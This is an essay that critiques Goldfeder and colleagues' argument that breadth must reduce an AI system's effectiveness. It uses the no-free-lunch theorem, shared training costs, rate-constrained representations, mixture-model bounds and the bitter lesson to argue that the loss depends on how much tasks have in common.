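For the premise that no method is best on every problem, Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The theorem concerns search. A problem $f$ gives a value to each of a finite number of options, and an algorithm tries the options one at a time without repeating any. It learns nothing about the problem except the values it finds. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the result for any two algorithms $a$ and $b$ as

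$$\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,b))\big).$$

$Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that algorithm $a$ finds in its first $m$ tries on problem $f$, and $c$ is any way of scoring that list. The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 if the score is exactly $k$ and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the problems on which one algorithm scores $k$. The two counts are equal for every $k$. All algorithms therefore have the same average score if the average covers every possible problem and weights them equally.

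Suppose each of four boxes either holds a prize or is empty, which gives 16 possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in 12 of the 16, whichever boxes they choose and even if the second choice depends on what was in the first. Knowing that there is exactly one prize doesn't help them choose, because any strategy finds it in two of the four arrangements that remain.

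Adding a fifth possibility, in which the first two boxes both hold prizes, makes some strategies better than others. Opening the first two boxes now succeeds in three cases out of five, while opening the last two succeeds in only two.

Igel and Toussaint show that if all the problems in a set are equally likely, the tie holds exactly when the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the values among the options always gives another problem in the set. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets of arrangements of the four boxes, only 31 have this property, and the proportion shrinks extremely fast as problems get larger. Realistic problems also tend to break the condition because similar options usually have similar values. For example, moving a robot's arm by a millimetre seldom turns a perfect grip into the worst possible one, but it could if the values were shuffled.

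The theorem therefore doesn't favour specialists. Averaged over all possible problems, a method designed for proteins does no better than a general one, and both do no better than random search. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the same result for learning from examples, where no classifier beats random guessing on new cases when all possible worlds count equally. A method that wins on some problems has to lose on others, but those others can be patternless problems that never come up. It can also offset large wins on a few problems with very small losses on many.

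Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against dismissing the theorem too quickly. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely, and he points out that showing some are more likely than others doesn't justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well only if it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. Even choosing the method that did best on held-out data assumes such alignment, because choosing the method that did worst would work just as well on average over all possible problems.

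Goldfeder and colleagues are right, then, that good performance requires assumptions about the problem, but the same assumption can be true of many tasks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks suit this structure well. If so, one method can be good at all of them.

The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the theorem, because the theorem compares methods and the conclusion is about trained systems. A limit on methods like AlphaZero's wouldn't show whether one network could play chess, shogi and Go.

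### Ten tasks on one budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero. This is true if the shares are equal, but a system could instead give half its energy to the most important task, a quarter to the next and so on. The first ten tasks would then get 99.9% of the energy. Real generalists also have a finite number of tasks.

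A bigger problem is that the argument treats each task as a separate expense. Suppose ten tasks each cost 1 unit of training to learn alone, and 0.8 of each unit goes on something all ten have in common, such as recognising objects. A system that learns all ten pays for the common part once and for the ten remaining parts separately, which comes to 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 units. Ten specialists would pay 10. With $n$ tasks and a common part $s$, the total for one shared system is

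$$s + n(1-s).$$

| Common part of each task | Cost of ten tasks together | Cost of ten specialists | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 10 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 10 | 18% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the common part takes 0.8 units to learn, a generalist with a budget of 2.8 units learns everything. Ten specialists splitting the same budget would get 0.28 units each, too little to learn even the common part. As the common part shrinks to zero, the budget the generalist needs rises to that of ten specialists combined.

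Someone who needs only one of the tasks can train a specialist with 1 unit, leaving 1.8 of the 2.8 units. If further training on that task still helps, using the remaining units for it can make the specialist better than the generalist. If the task is already learned about as well as it can be, the two systems perform equally well on it.

We can use the formula to estimate the common part in two real cases. The 2.9-fold saving in updates for 16 robot tasks in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* implies a common part of about 0.7, if we treat the results as equally good. The 4% saving that Longpre and colleagues' estimates give for four languages implies only about 0.05. These conversions are rough, but they show why, under the same finite budget, training one broad system can take much less training than separate systems in one case and almost as much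 in another.

The example leaves out interference. Suppose that sharing a system adds $k$ units to the cost of each task, because the system has to undo damage from the others. The shared system is then cheaper than separate specialists only if

$$nk < (n-1)s.$$

For ten tasks with a common part of 0.8, a shared system needs fewer resources than separate systems only if interference stays below 0.72 units per task. If the tasks have nothing in common, any interference makes the shared system need more. Finite resources alone therefore don't determine whether breadth reduces effectiveness. It also depends on whether the tasks help one another more than they interfere.

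### When tasks compete for room

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Their premise is therefore only that tasks can compete, which can't establish that breadth must reduce effectiveness.

Stiles and Wornell (2026), in *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, work out a case in which the effect of breadth depends on how many bits a system keeps about each input. This limit is different from a limit on parameters or computation. Suppose each input has 16 independent features, and a specialist keeps information about four of them while a generalist spreads its bits evenly over all 16. With 8 bits, the specialist uses 2 for each of its features and removes 15/16 of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about them. The generalist uses half a bit for each feature and removes only half of the uncertainty. With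 64 bits, the generalist removes more than 99% of the uncertainty about every feature, while the specialist still keeps no information about the other 12.

They prove that the specialist does better when the budget is small enough and the generalist does better when it is large enough, provided the specialist's features are more useful than average for the test tasks but leave out something those tasks need. Tests on photographs of faces showed similar crossovers.

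The condition about missing information matters for Goldfeder and colleagues' conclusion about the specialist's own task. If that task depends equally on the four features and on nothing else, the specialist has allocated its bits optimally. The generalist gets closer as the budget grows but never overtakes it. Breadth still reduces performance in this case, but the loss can become too small to notice.

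A generalist can also lose because its training divides the budget badly among tasks. Stiles and Wornell give an example with one common task that needs moderate precision and one rare task that needs much more. With 8 bits, the best allocation gives all of them to the common task. With 32 bits, the rare task should get more than half. They show that any training objective of a standard type that stays the same at both budgets results in more than 5.67 times the lowest possible loss for at least one of the budgets. A better objective would reduce that loss without making the system narrower.

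Something similar may explain a result in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), where merging four specialists trained on 5 billion tokens each gave a better model than training a single model on a 20-billion-token mixture. The merged model is also a generalist and has the same architecture, so limited capacity can't explain why the model trained on the mixture did worse.

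Goldfeder and colleagues also treat the use of mixture-of-experts networks, which use different parts for different inputs, as an admission that specialisation works better. But such a network is still a generalist as a whole. If specialised parts can let a generalist avoid the loss, the argument is about how to build a generalist rather than whether to build one.

### Losing 10 bits, running 1,024 models

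A system that handles many kinds of problem often has to work out which kind it is facing. It makes extra errors while doing so, and it needs extra computation. The extra error can be tiny even when the extra computation is enormous.

Suppose we have 1,024 models that predict a sequence, such as a text or a series of measurements, and we don't know which is best. Let $P_i(x)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to the whole sequence $x$. A mixture with equal weights gives it the average of these probabilities. None of them is negative, so the average is at least as large as the best model's own contribution to it:

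$$P_{\text{mix}}(x)=\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{i=1}^{1024}P_i(x)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1024}\,P_{\text{best}}(x).$$

The loss in bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability. Since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, taking $-\log_2$ of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 P_{\text{mix}}(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 P_{\text{best}}(x)+10.$$

The mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits more than the best model's, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, that averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction.

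The loss is small because the mixture quickly gives more weight to the models that predict best. It predicts each new item by averaging the models' predictions, weighted by how well each has done so far. If the best model always gives the correct item twice the probability that the others do, its weight rises from about 0.1% to 50% after 10 items and to 99.9% after 20.

This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the bound only compares the mixture with the best of its own models, which may all be useless on patternless data. A system that contains ten equally weighted specialists and has to work out which one fits loses at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, to the best of them. If the weights are unequal, a model with starting weight $w$ can beat the mixture by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. If the weights halve with each extra bit of complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's measure,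 the mixture can include every computable model and lose only about as many bits as it takes to describe the best one, although no computer can run that mixture.

Even the small mixture may be impractical. All 1,024 models have to be trained, and all of them have to run for every prediction, which takes 1,024 times the computation of running one. If each has a billion parameters of two bytes each, together they need about 2 terabytes of memory. With roughly the same computation per prediction, one could run a single specialist 1,024 times as large, which might well improve on the best of the 1,024 by more than 10 bits.

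Dropping models that have predicted badly saves computation, but the 10-bit guarantee fails if a dropped model would have turned out best. If the user says which task it is, only one model has to run, but all of them still need storage. Distilling the models into one network also saves storage, but works only if the network has enough capacity to reproduce their predictions.

One of Goldfeder and colleagues' better arguments is also about computation. They point out that planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, and that a specialist can avoid the hardest cases by limiting the environments it deals with. But a generalist can do the specialist's job without solving those cases either. It can use the same shortcut on the easy kinds of problem, although it has to store the shortcut and recognise when it applies.

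### A theorem in favour of generalists

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a result called "Generalist advantage". The theory describes a model by which states of the world it can distinguish. The model has to make the same predictions for any two states it can't distinguish. Its excess loss is how much worse it predicts than a model given the exact state, assuming it makes the best use of what it can distinguish. The excess is zero only if the model distinguishes every pair of states that require different predictions.

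Suppose two illnesses need the same first aid but different drugs. A specialist in first aid can treat them as one illness without doing its job any worse. If someone asks it which drug to give, and the illnesses are equally common, the best it can do is give each drug a probability of 50%. Its excess loss is then one bit per question about these patients. If the two illnesses make up a tenth of all cases, its average excess loss on drug questions is at least 0.1 bits.

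According to the theorem, a generalist with zero excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks also has zero excess loss on each task, because excess losses can't be negative and so average to zero only if they are all zero. A specialist that fails to separate two states has a positive excess loss on any task that needs the distinction. The generalist therefore does better on any set of questions that tests that distinction.

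Zero excess loss is a very strong condition because the generalist has to keep every distinction that any of its tasks needs. Dalla Riva also proves that some excess loss is unavoidable if no setting of the network's weights can keep them all. Even when a suitable setting exists, training may not find it, and a real model may make poor use of the distinctions it has learned.

An average excess close to zero guarantees much less than an average of exactly zero. An average excess of 0.01 bits over 100 tasks is compatible with an excess of a full bit on one task and none on the other 99. A specialist could be far better at that one task.

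The theorem guarantees only that the generalist matches a specialist on the specialist's own task, because the specialist can also reach zero excess loss. The generalist's advantage comes entirely from other tasks. The theorem still counts against the claim that breadth must reduce performance, since a large enough and perfectly trained generalist would lose no performance. Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on very small transformers, so the results don't show how close large models come to this ideal.

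### The bitter lesson

Many people see the history of AI as evidence against specialisation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) explains why general methods keep beating built-in human knowledge in the long run. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the field into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and as computation gets cheaper, a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes these systems. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

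Goldfeder and colleagues agree with the lesson but say it concerns domain knowledge, not domain specialisation. They argue that as computation grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

In Sutton's own examples, general methods produced specialist programs. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, a general method, but it only played chess. The winning Go programs learned by self-play, which works for many games, but they were specialists too. In the Gato paper, Reed and colleagues extended Sutton's lesson, writing that generic models have also tended to overtake specialised ones eventually. That may prove true, but it is a separate claim that Sutton's evidence from chess and Go doesn't support.

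Cheaper computation partly weakens the argument from finite resources, because tasks compete less for capacity in a larger network. But a specialist can use the extra computation too. Growth in computation should therefore shrink the losses that come from a lack of capacity, without necessarily making generalists better than specialists.

The lesson also applies to choosing training data. Someone who trains a system only on proteins assumes that no other data would help, which is a human judgement about the field. That judgement would have been wrong in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, where networks learned the hard task only if they also trained on its component tasks.

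### The version that survives

The parity experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a specialist always beats a generalist on its own task, if "specialist" means a system trained on that task alone. A defender could reply that a sensible specialist would practise the component tasks too. This leads to a version of the argument that is certainly true. Let $B$ be the set of all systems that someone could build on a given budget. Any generalist $g$ that fits the budget belongs to $B$, so

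$$\max_{s \in B} S_i(s) \;\ge\; S_i(g).$$

On task $i$, no generalist can beat the best system that could be built with the same budget, because the generalist is one of those systems. The best system could be narrow, but it could also be a general model trained further on the task, or the generalist itself.

A generalist does strictly worse than a specialist at a task only if some resource is limited and using it on other tasks helps that task less than using it directly would. Both conditions probably hold for predicting protein structures and folding laundry when resources are tight, because the two tasks have so little in common. They are much less likely to hold for mathematics and programming in a large language model. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, but measuring the size of the loss would require a matched generalist to compare it with.

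The argument is therefore a sound warning that breadth can substantially reduce effectiveness when tasks are unrelated and resources are scarce, but it does not prove that every generalist must be noticeably worse than a specialist. The size of the loss depends mainly on how much the tasks have in common, which we cannot infer from the no-free-lunch theorem or from the fact that resources are finite.
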